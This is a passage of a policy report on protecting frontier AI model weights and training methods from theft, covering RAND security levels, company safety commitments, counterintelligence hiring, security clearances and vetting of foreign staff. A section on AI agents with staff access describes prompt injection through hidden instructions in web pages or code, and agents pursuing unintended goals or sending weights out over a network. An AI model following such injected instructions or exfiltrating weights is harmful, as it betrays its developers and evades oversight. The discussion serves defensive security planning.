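- A training method might fit in a two-page note, which would get through the slow connection in about a twentieth of a second.
- A model on sale has to send out a lot of data. One megabit per second is about 20,000 words of plain text per second, which is plenty for a research team. But if a million customers are each receiving 40 words a second, the company needs almost 2 gigabits per second, and at that speed the whole model could leave in a little over two hours.

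The limit therefore works best while only the company's own staff are using the model, which is also when the weights are most worth stealing. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others calling them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different uses, since a limit that hardly affects a research team could severely disrupt a service open to the public.

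### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. The methods range from guessing passwords to bribery, extortion and military takeover. Most had already worked against real targets, though usually not AI companies. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

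The report then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each one should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Two-step login, access records, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security tests |
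| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, copy-resistant software, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret information |

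RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, but they assume very different amounts of effort on each target. RAND says SL4's attackers can run more than 100 operations at that level a year, so each target gets limited attention. SL5's attackers choose a handful of targets and build tools for each. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes a strong attacker already knows how to get through several.

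Attackers below the SL4 level probably can't use eight of the 38 routes. A security team that has mostly dealt with criminals may never have had to think about those eight. States also have an economic advantage, because once they find an unknown software flaw, they can use it against many targets at little extra cost.

The measures for the upper security levels are informed guesses. RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than a few dozen. A company that claims to meet SL4 has therefore followed a sensible list of measures, but nobody can be sure that they work.

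Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working toward SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier companies were between finishing SL2 and securely reaching SL3. A few might have had some SL4 measures, and some were much further behind. This was a personal estimate by someone campaigning for better security, and the companies have probably improved since. But even SL3 isn't designed to stop a state that has singled out one company.

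### What it would take to reach SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Two projects from 2026 are more hopeful, but each has large conditions.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings for running finished models, and concludes that companies or agencies could build them now with proven technology. The buildings would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Because they would also have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, RAND recommends them for national security work, emergency services and pilot projects. They would suit an intelligence agency that wants to use a model safely, but wouldn't help much with research, since researchers change their software every day.

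Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, try to cover research and training too. Their draft comes from a nonprofit task force whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though contributors don't necessarily endorse it. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with about 1,000 skilled people, up to $1 billion and several years. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

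The draft puts frontier research on a network with no internet connection. That network contains even more isolated "weight enclaves", the only places where the most sensitive weights may exist. Each enclave occupies a single building and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. The limit works only if the model is much bigger than the answers people need from it, so the draft suggests trimming the answers, for example by removing the model's written reasoning before they leave the enclave.

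Visitors to the secure areas pass through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two fully vetted people must be present at all times. Phones and other wireless devices are banned. Data sent by cable between two sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data.

This would stop engineers from writing and testing code interactively inside an enclave, because only tested and signed programs may run there. Experiments would mostly take place in the wider isolated network. Training one model across several data centers might become impractical, since large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted drives. The draft treats this as an open question and asks for better ideas.

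Some of the delay is outside the companies' control. The draft calls for chips that protect a model even from the computer they are plugged into, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on that computer's main processor for part of the job. Chipmakers need years to add such features. Certain high-grade encryption devices and a program for making chips in trusted factories are available only to government agencies and their contractors.

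Timing is also a problem. Thiergart and colleagues mainly want SL5 for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, and they note that OpenAI expects to have such models by 2028. If both forecasts are right, the models could exist before the buildings meant to protect them are finished.

### What strong security costs

Nobody seems to have published a credible cost estimate for SL4 or SL5. Lost research time may well cost more than the construction. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research and the new rules make its researchers 10% slower, a slowdown Aschenbrenner was willing to accept, it loses roughly $1 billion worth of research a year.

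The estimate of a tenth may be too low. Thiergart thought that the extreme compartmentation typical of government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" at an AI company, and that few leading engineers would agree to live beside a data center in the desert. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would disrupt work. Nobody will know the true figure until a company tries these rules on a real team for several months.

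Governments could make the bargain more attractive. Thiergart suggests giving companies cheaper electricity or exemptions from some building regulations if they reach a certain level. Both would help firms that are short of power and in a hurry to build.

### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

RAND's scale was designed for weights, but a spy may prefer to steal the methods for training them. According to another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that stole a year's worth of improvements would gain about as much as it would from nearly tripling its supply of chips. That would be especially valuable to China, which is short of chips.

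The report lists 44 ways to steal such methods and sets out five further security levels. Many of the easiest ways involve people rather than computers. For example, a researcher might give away too much in a conference talk or complain to a friend about a failed experiment. The experts consulted thought even weak attackers could exploit such carelessness.

The main defense is compartmentation, which reduces the number of computers that hold a method and the number of people who know all of it. One team might know how the company selects its training data and another how it schedules the training, while only a few managers know both. But compartmentation also makes it harder for researchers to solve problems together, as it did at Los Alamos.

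The first two levels are mostly good habits that many companies may already have. The third adds formal labels for sensitive documents, a divided network and an insider-threat program. A company could probably manage that without changing its character. The fourth and fifth might require it to shield its offices against eavesdropping, vet staff to government standards, and restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

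Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods. This is probably about right for most methods, because rivals will often discover them independently within months and heavy restrictions would slow every researcher. A company could still apply much tighter rules to the two or three discoveries it thinks would take others years to make.

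### What the companies promise in writing

Eleven companies' safety policies cover the security of model weights, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluator METR. The five discussed here differ a good deal in which attackers they have in mind:

- **Anthropic.** Its "ASL-3" security standard aims to protect weights against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excludes states that specifically target the company, and about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under the standard.
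- **Google.** Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. For models that people could seriously misuse, it now recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds defenses against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states to RAND's SL2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.
- **OpenAI.** The company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability. It describes general practices, such as layered defenses and access controls, without specifying which attackers they should stop.
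- **Meta.** Its February 2025 framework would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team, with protection against hacking and theft. For the most dangerous category, it promises such protection only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.
- **xAI.** The company's August 2025 framework aims to stop a motivated attacker who isn't a state.

None of the five companies unconditionally promises to stop a state that specifically targets it. OpenAI, Meta and xAI may have promised more since 2025 in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53.

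Google has raised its security standard, but with a large loophole. It may treat weaker security as adequate if it matches how other developers protect similar models. Google argues that some safeguards do society little good unless every company adopts them. This is partly true, because a spy who can't steal Google's model may be able to steal an equally good one elsewhere. But if every company adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others to improve first.

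Anthropic has weakened its promises twice. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it changed a footnote listing the people its ASL-3 standard does not protect against. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excludes all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state has compromised. The standard therefore does not protect against an engineer recruited by a foreign service, the main kind of person a counterintelligence program exists to catch.

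The second, broader change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. The original, as the company explained, used "if-then" commitments: if a model became dangerous enough, stricter safeguards had to follow, including better protection against theft. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates recommendations for the whole industry from a roadmap of the company's own goals, which it doesn't treat as firm commitments. Anthropic made the change partly because it might be unable to meet the highest security levels alone, and it cited RAND's judgment about SL5.

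The rewrite is more honest than a promise the company couldn't keep. It also removes some useful pressure, because executives who have publicly promised to stop until their security improves have a strong reason to pay for the improvement. Anthropic has kept some of that pressure by publishing its goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects, planned partly to find new ways of protecting information. In April it reported that it had launched them and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

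### What the companies are doing

AI companies have reportedly tightened their security practices, even where their written commitments are no stricter. Constantin, summarizing a Financial Times investigation from November 2026, describes "tented spaces" and turnstiles that close off parts of OpenAI's offices. OpenAI meets visitors in a separate area with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building in Menlo Park, which other staff can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need permission to visit.

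The companies have also hired people who used to do this work for the government. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. It has also recruited from the CIA, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

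Figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reported by Ma, suggest that these aren't just a few prominent appointments:

| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not reported | Not reported | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The hiring figures are only a rough guide, because security job titles overlap and the figures don't subtract people who left. Still, hiring at both AI companies more than doubled in a year, and most of that hiring must have happened before the arrest at OpenAI in October and the Nvidia scandal in November.

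A former FBI agent knows how foreign intelligence services recruit people and can teach engineers to recognize an attempt. But the agent no longer has access to intercepted messages, so the company still needs the government's warnings. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for such people exceeds supply. Companies may therefore be hiring some people the agencies would have liked to keep.

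### Weak points outside the company

A frontier AI company can secure its own offices and still have its weights stolen through another company. Many AI companies rent computers from cloud providers, whose technicians maintain the machines. Confidential computing would hide the weights even from the machines' owner. Until it works fully, the AI company relies on the cloud provider's physical security and staff vetting as well as its own.

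Contractors also need access to repair the cooling system, clean the offices and replace broken servers, and they usually get less scrutiny than engineers. Under the SL5 draft, a fully vetted employee would have to escort every contractor who enters a secure area and record what the contractor does there. This would be a real burden at a large data center, where something breaks every day.

The hardware also has weaknesses. Arnold cites an experiment in which researchers reconstructed the design of a small AI model just by measuring the hardware's power use. Doing this to a frontier model would be much harder, and no one is publicly known to have done it. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, today's AI hardware is poorly defended against such attacks, and chipmakers' secrecy about their designs makes it difficult for outside researchers to check.

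IAPS, a think tank, shares Feith's worry about Chinese power equipment and extends it to cables and cooling systems. It also expects companies to build many data centers outside the West, where electricity and permits are easier to get but spies may be able to reach the buildings more easily.

FAI, another think tank, found that the most widely used security standards weren't written for clusters that train AI. They focus on traffic entering and leaving a building, but a training run moves enormous amounts of data between chips inside it, often too fast for normal monitoring tools. An intruder who reaches the separate network that administrators use to control the servers could spread through the whole cluster. Shutting the cluster down to investigate would waste expensive computing time, so managers may be tempted to wait.

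The government has begun to fill the gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published for NIST in July, compares AI data centers with older supercomputers and makes basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as a response to the AI Action Plan's call for data center standards. The public comment period closed in September. NIST's guidance is normally voluntary, although a cloud customer could write it into a contract.

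The companies will also have to limit what their new outside auditors can access. An auditor checking for dangerous behavior may need to question an unreleased model at length but does not need to copy it. The company can provide a monitored computer on its own premises, apply the same logging and approval rules as for staff, and keep the auditor's notes there too. The notes need protection because a list of the company's unfixed weaknesses would be very useful to a spy.

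### When AI agents have staff access

Frontier companies increasingly use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and an agent needs some of the same access as the engineer it helps. A foreign service can try to manipulate an agent without recruiting anyone, by hiding instructions in a web page or public code that the agent may read and follow. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software, and sometimes a person, has checked it. They concede that no known method reliably catches a sophisticated attempt.

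Agents also change the scale of the problem. A company might employ 2,000 engineers whose judgment varies, but run 10,000 copies of one agent that all share the same weakness. A trick that works on one copy may well work on the rest before anyone reads the logs. An agent could also cause harm with no foreign service involved, by pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. Thiergart and colleagues count this as an insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specifically for it.

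Some of the usual defenses against insiders don't apply to AI agents. A company can't check an agent's finances or interview its former colleagues, and the threat of prison won't deter it. Technical controls should work at least as well on agents as on people. An agent can't carry a drive out of the building, so it has to send the model weights over a network, where a hardware limit on the transfer rate would slow it down. A company can also give an agent permission for a single task and withdraw it an hour later, which human engineers would find very frustrating.

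If one agent asks to open the weights and another copy of the same agent approves, a single hidden instruction might fool both, so two-person approval should include at least one human who has time to read the request. That will become harder to arrange as agents make more requests, because a tired engineer who approves 300 of them a day provides little security.

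## Can security clearances and staff vetting work at AI companies?

Even with isolated servers and two-person approvals, some people can copy a model, so someone has to decide who they should be. The US government uses security clearances to make such decisions about millions of workers, and Arnold proposes extending the system to developers of high-risk models. Clearances work well for letting a few people at each company hear classified warnings. They suit research staff much less well, because most AI research is unclassified and many researchers aren't American citizens. A company would have to rely on its own vetting for most of its staff.

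### How a person gets a clearance

An engineer can't apply for a clearance without an employer. Under the federal contractor security rules in the eCFR, the company must first determine that the engineer needs classified information to carry out a classified contract. It must also keep clearance requests to a minimum and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees."

The engineer then fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, travel, past jobs, debts, drug use and criminal record. A company security officer checks that the form is complete but may not use the answers for anything else, so a company worried about an engineer's foreign ties can't learn about them from the clearance application.

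Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check records and interview people where necessary. Some agencies also require a polygraph. An official called an adjudicator then judges the results against 13 guidelines. The U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* lists them as allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

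No single problem automatically disqualifies an applicant. As RAND explains, adjudicators make an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person, but they resolve any doubt in favor of national security. An American engineer with parents in Shanghai might therefore be denied a clearance without having done anything wrong.

Successful applicants sign a nondisclosure agreement and may see only the classified information their work requires. Continuous vetting, which uses automated checks on cleared people between formal reviews, has largely replaced reinvestigations every five years or so. About 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances.

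The checks produce alerts faster than officials can resolve them. In one quarter of 2026, the number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Contractors complain that DCSA gives no timetable for resolving alerts, even though an employee with an open alert may be unable to move to a new project.

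### How long it takes

Staff at an AI company would wait in the same line as other contractors. These are the latest averages for a first clearance, which DCSA gave to an advisory committee of officials and contractors in 2026:

| Level | Starting the case | Investigation | Judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |

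These figures look worse than older ones partly because they include the slowest cases, whereas DCSA used to report only the fastest 90%. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that government-wide averages also look better because they include many military recruits. The Performance Accountability Council, for example, put Top Secret investigations at only 60 days, but that figure covered the fastest 90% and left out the judgment stage, which is now the longest one for contractors.

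While a clearance is pending, officials may grant temporary access for up to a year if they have found nothing adverse, though never to non-citizens. An engineer who has to wait the full eight months could miss an entire generation of models.

DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, one of its analytics and innovation chiefs, said AI could cut parts of the process from "months to hours", according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). The software would make many small decisions and give a human analyst the evidence for the final one. Nehmer didn't name the system. The claim is plausible for collecting records, and a well-organized file might speed up the judgment stage too, but the averages above show little sign of improvement so far.

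DCSA's history is a reason for caution. Overbaugh, its acting director, told a House committee that the agency had been in "an identity crisis" and had failed at its core purpose (*Overbaugh Written Statement*, 2026). Overbaugh expected the full reform of vetting, which is years late, to be finished in fiscal 2028. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that agencies had missed their goals for nearly every phase of the process and that first Top Secret clearances had taken steadily longer from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

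The number of AI researchers to clear is a smaller obstacle than these delays suggest. DCSA carried out 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal 2025, so clearing 10,000 researchers would add about 7% to one year's Top Secret caseload. The harder problems are finding a legal basis for clearing them and dealing with those who aren't citizens.

### Clearing a company with foreign investors

A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before its staff can work on anything classified. It gets one through the National Industrial Security Program, which governs classified work by contractors. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which must be organized and located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat program also need personal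 clearances.

The company needs a further approval to store classified material. The cost of secure rooms and computers deters small firms. NISPPAC (2026), the advisory committee that received DCSA's figures, describes providers that let small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on shared systems.

Officials also check for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The company must disclose its foreign interests on a standard form. Officials then consider the sensitivity of the information the company would see, the kind of stake the foreign investor holds, and whether the investor's country has a record of spying on the United States.

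The remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has, as a chart from NDIA, a defense industry association, shows:

- If a minority investor has no right to a board seat, the board may only need to pass a resolution that shuts the investor out of classified information, and certify every year that it still works.
- If a minority investor does have that right, the company may sign a security control agreement and add at least one outside director who is a cleared US citizen.
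- If a foreign owner has effective control, a special security agreement lets it keep a voice on the board but not a majority. Under a stricter proxy agreement, cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares.

Frontier AI companies would have plenty of foreign investment to disclose. Sovereign funds from Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic, and SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi have invested in OpenAI. These investments would not necessarily prevent a clearance, since a small stake without a board seat is among the easier cases to approve.

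The Pentagon wants to extend FOCI checks to unclassified work. A rule it proposed in May (Federal Register, 2026) would require companies bidding for contracts worth more than $5 million to disclose their owners, and would give those with a foreign influence problem 90 days to reduce the risk. The Pentagon estimates the rule could affect 37,740 companies. Frontier AI developers might not be covered, because the rule exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a particular contract is risky. The rule was still a proposal after comments closed in July, according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*.

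### What a clearance doesn't cover

A security clearance governs access to classified information, and most of an AI company's weights and training methods aren't classified. Engineers with and without clearances may therefore open the same files. The company could restrict access to its weights to cleared staff, but it couldn't get clearances for that purpose because it can request them only for classified work.

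Facility clearances are limited in the same way. A large company can put its classified work in a subsidiary with its own clearance and locked offices, while its researchers elsewhere work as before. Even a genuine clearance may therefore provide almost no evidence of how well the company guards its next model.

Clearances can indirectly help protect unclassified secrets. Cleared employees have to report certain foreign travel and contacts, and the government keeps checking their records, which might deter or expose misuse of those secrets. But a company gets this benefit only for employees who need classified information for some other reason.

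### Researchers who aren't citizens

"Non-U.S. citizens do not qualify for a security clearance," according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. But in rare cases, officials grant a limited access authorization to a foreigner with unusual skills that a classified contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is available. It allows access only up to the Secret level, covers one program, and ends when the program does.

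The authorization also excludes intelligence information, so its holder couldn't hear a classified warning about foreign spies, the main thing an AI company would want a clearance for. The holder can see only information that officials have approved for release to the holder's own country, which in practice must rule out nearly everything for a Chinese citizen.

Nobody has published the share of non-citizens at each frontier company. The best available figures measure related things:

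- About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a July 2023 count by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, cites this figure.
- The same article cites a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.
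- Immigrants founded two-thirds of the top American AI startups, and most people in the United States with AI doctorates were born abroad, according to the Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025).

These figures don't show how many people a clearance rule would exclude, because many foreign-born researchers have become citizens and can apply for clearances, and some of the foreign-educated were born in America. The 38% that Ro Khanna gave Congress for researchers "of Chinese origin" may well come from the same tracker, which records where people studied rather than their nationality. Still, a senior researcher told Harris and Harris that foreigners make up well over half of the research staff at the leading labs, and that may not be far wrong. A company with a citizens-only rule could lose a large part of its research team.

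### What a company may do alone

A private company can vet people without asking the government, and much of the useful work is legally simple. It can verify identities in person, call former employers, ask about outside jobs and conflicts of interest, and monitor its own computers. It should apply these measures to everyone in the same kind of job. They would catch many of the applicants using false identities that Anthropic described to investors.

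Companies face more rules when they hire an outside investigator. Federal law requires them to tell the candidate in writing, get permission, and provide a copy of the report before rejecting anyone because of it. California, where most frontier developers are based, also requires them to describe the nature and scope of the inquiry. Lyons told the Senate that these disclosure rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared" with the candidate.

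Lyons has a point, since a report might reveal that the investigator knows about a foreign front company. But the right to a copy also protects people from mistakes. A candidate with a common name may discover that the investigator has confused them with someone else.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants or staff. A company investigating a particular theft may ask an employee to take one if it has reasonable suspicion and puts its reasons in writing, but the employee can refuse. Federal agencies can test the staff of some of their contractors.

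The law also limits vetting by nationality. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, so a company can't reject a Chinese American because Beijing recruits among people of Chinese descent. A separate immigration law generally forbids preferring citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, unless another law or a government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas have less protection. A company may refuse to sponsor any visas, but it can't refuse only Chinese applicants.

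Some employers have cited export controls to justify such preferences, but the Justice Department has rejected the argument. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that its export checks had led it to demand unnecessary documents from non-citizens.

Export controls sometimes restrict what foreign staff may see. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export, and the company may need a license. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under this rule. A Chinese engineer with a green card can therefore receive technology that would require a license for a Chinese colleague on a work visa, though a security team can infer very little from their immigration status about which of them is more likely to spy.

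Advanced chip designs often need a license, but most AI training methods don't. In May 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned a rule that would have controlled the most advanced model weights. Officials can still impose sudden controls on a particular product. In June 2026 the department sent a letter restricting Anthropic's newest models. The restrictions also covered the company's foreign employees, so Anthropic had to cut off their access too. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

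The letter revived a worry in the industry. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report by The Information that officials had earlier suggested barring all foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, and that companies had persuaded them not to include this in the June executive order.

### Khawam and Schnabel's proposal

Khawam and Schnabel want companies to vet people according to the harm their access could do. They borrow the idea of a technology control plan, a written procedure that defense contractors and chipmakers have used for decades to decide who may see controlled technology. Their version would work roughly like this:

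- **Most staff** would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- **Staff who question unreleased models or test them for help with weapons or hacking** would also face a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties.
- **The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards** would face the closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and criteria adapted from the government's 13 guidelines.

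The company would also log employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' responses. Access logs in most industries record who opened a stored file, but an unreleased AI model can generate controlled information that was not in any file, so file logs alone would not capture it.

Some people would still need export licenses. Certain exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but there is no comparable one for Chinese citizens. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese citizens. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore keep Chinese citizens out of some weapons tests but let them do other work.

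In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, which could include "assisting with personnel vetting." Khawam and Schnabel suggest that officials keep the sensitive evidence to themselves and share only a recommendation on whether an employee should have access. They also suggest that Congress override California's disclosure rules for a narrow set of jobs.

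The proposal handles the citizenship problem better than clearances do, because a company can vet anyone, whatever their citizenship. It is also close to what John Yang asked for when he told Congress to judge people by their conduct.

But secret recommendations could be unfair. A contractor who is refused a clearance is normally told why and can appeal. Under this plan, an engineer might lose a job because of evidence that neither the engineer nor the company had seen. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring an independent official who holds a clearance to review each refusal.

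The tiers also reflect an interest in export law and concentrate on foreign staff, but a counterintelligence program would need to vet citizens in the same jobs just as carefully. A researcher who knows the company's best training method but can't move its weights might face only the middle level of scrutiny, although the method could be worth as much to a rival as the weights.

### Five spies among 5,000 employees

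When very few employees are spies, even a very good screening test will flag far more innocent people than spies. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, 5 of whom are spies, and uses a test that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags only 5% of innocent people. The test would flag 4 spies and about 250 innocent employees.

The test flags 4 of the 5 spies. It also flags 5% of the other 4,995 employees, or about 250 people. Only about 1 in 64 of the 254 flagged is a spy. The fifth spy has passed and now looks more trustworthy than before. If the company had no spies, the test would still flag 250 people.

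A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. An equally accurate one would leave about 3 spies and 12 or 13 innocent people flagged. But two tests that both count relatives in China as a risk will make the same mistakes about the same people.

The harm depends on what the company does with the people the test flags. If a security officer spends an hour looking at each person's recent downloads, the company can clear most of them in a few weeks without their ever knowing. If it suspends all 254, it ruins many careers to stop four spies, and other good researchers may leave for fear of being suspended next.

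The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, made a similar calculation in its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. The Energy Department had commissioned the study after security scandals at its nuclear laboratories. The panel imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a fairly generous accuracy for the polygraph. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, it would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people. Reducing that number to about 40 would let 8 of the 10 spies pass.

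That first setting wrongly flags 16% of innocent people, while the example above assumes 5%, which is more favorable to the company. The panel concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for screening the laboratories' staff, though it accepted that they might deter some people or prompt confessions. Federal guidelines now forbid officials to refuse a clearance because of a polygraph alone, according to *Security Clearance Adjudicative Guidelines*, a ClearanceJobs guide.

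### Whom should a company vet?

An AI company and the government could focus vetting on a few people who deal with the agencies, on everyone near the model weights, or on the whole research staff. The table shows the results of applying the same test to each group in the imaginary company. The results depend on the assumption that spies try to get close to the most valuable work, which is reasonable but can't be checked.

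| Group | People | Spies among them | Spies flagged, on average | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who deal with agencies | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone near the weights | 250 | 2 | 1.6 | 12 |
| Whole research staff | 2,000 | 4 | 3.2 | 100 |

Among staff who work near the model weights, about 1 in 9 of the people flagged is a spy, compared with about 1 in 32 across the research staff. Investigators can thoroughly investigate the 14 people flagged near the weights, but they would probably have to rush through the 103 flagged across the research staff.

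**Clearing a few liaison staff** is the easiest option. Agencies could tell them which foreign service is targeting the company and how. Banks and power companies already have cleared staff for this purpose, and the Department of Homeland Security runs a program for sharing classified information with the owners of critical infrastructure. But liaison staff often can't repeat what they hear. A security chief who learns from an intercepted message that a spy has approached an engineer may be unable to tell the engineer's manager why the engineer has lost access. Agencies can help by writing a second version of the warning that leaves out its source. Clearing liaison staff also doesn't, by itself, help find spies among other employees.

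**Vetting everyone with access to model weights** gives the most protection per person inconvenienced, and companies can vet non-citizens too. They should also repeat the checks. Linwei Ding began stealing from Google about three years after joining, so a check at hiring might have found nothing, but a later one could have found his work for Chinese companies.

But Ding took plans for chips and data centers rather than weights, so a program that vetted only people with access to the weights might not have included him. The recorder at OpenAI was allegedly in an executive conference room. A company would therefore do better to list its most valuable secrets first, including unpublished methods, and then vet everyone with access to them.

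**Clearing the whole research staff** would let government investigators check everyone against classified records that no company has. It would also cause the longest delays and exclude most non-citizens. Congress would probably have to change the law or create a classified program first, because ordinary AI research gives officials no grounds to sponsor anyone for a clearance. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors restraint in foreign policy, argues that excluding people by nationality reduces the supply of talent, sends it elsewhere and speeds up China's own research. Its argument is about students and research in general, but it seems at least as strong for AI companies, which compete worldwide for a small number of people.

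Clearances have also failed to stop some very damaging spies, including Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall at Los Alamos. Aldrich Ames, an American citizen, had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed two polygraphs afterwards, and he paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning less than $70,000 a year. Ana Montes, also an American citizen, was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, and she spied there for 16 years. She spied out of conviction rather than for money, so there was no unexplained wealth to find.

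Clearances may still be useful despite these cases. Almost 4 million people are now in the government's main continuous vetting program, and only a handful of spies reach court each year. Nobody knows how many other would-be spies the system has rejected or deterred, or how many it has missed. Modern financial checks might have caught Ames much sooner, but they probably wouldn't have caught Montes. An AI company that had cleared its whole staff would still need to monitor who was copying its files.

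## Which agency should lead, and what should each side give?

Suppose an AI company's security chief finds that an engineer has been copying files and meeting a foreign businessman. The chief could reasonably call any of five federal agencies, but each could handle only part of the case. Congress has debated for years whether to put one agency in charge of counterintelligence. The NSA has reportedly become more involved with the AI companies than the public knew.

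### Five agencies and one engineer

The FBI could get a warrant, watch the engineer and make an arrest, but it might not learn who had sent the businessman unless the NSA had intercepted a foreign intelligence service's messages. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and wouldn't investigate the engineer itself. NCSC writes the national counterintelligence strategy but has no field agents. CISA could check the company's network for intruders, but that wouldn't help much against a thief with a valid password. CAISI could estimate how much harm a stolen model might do.

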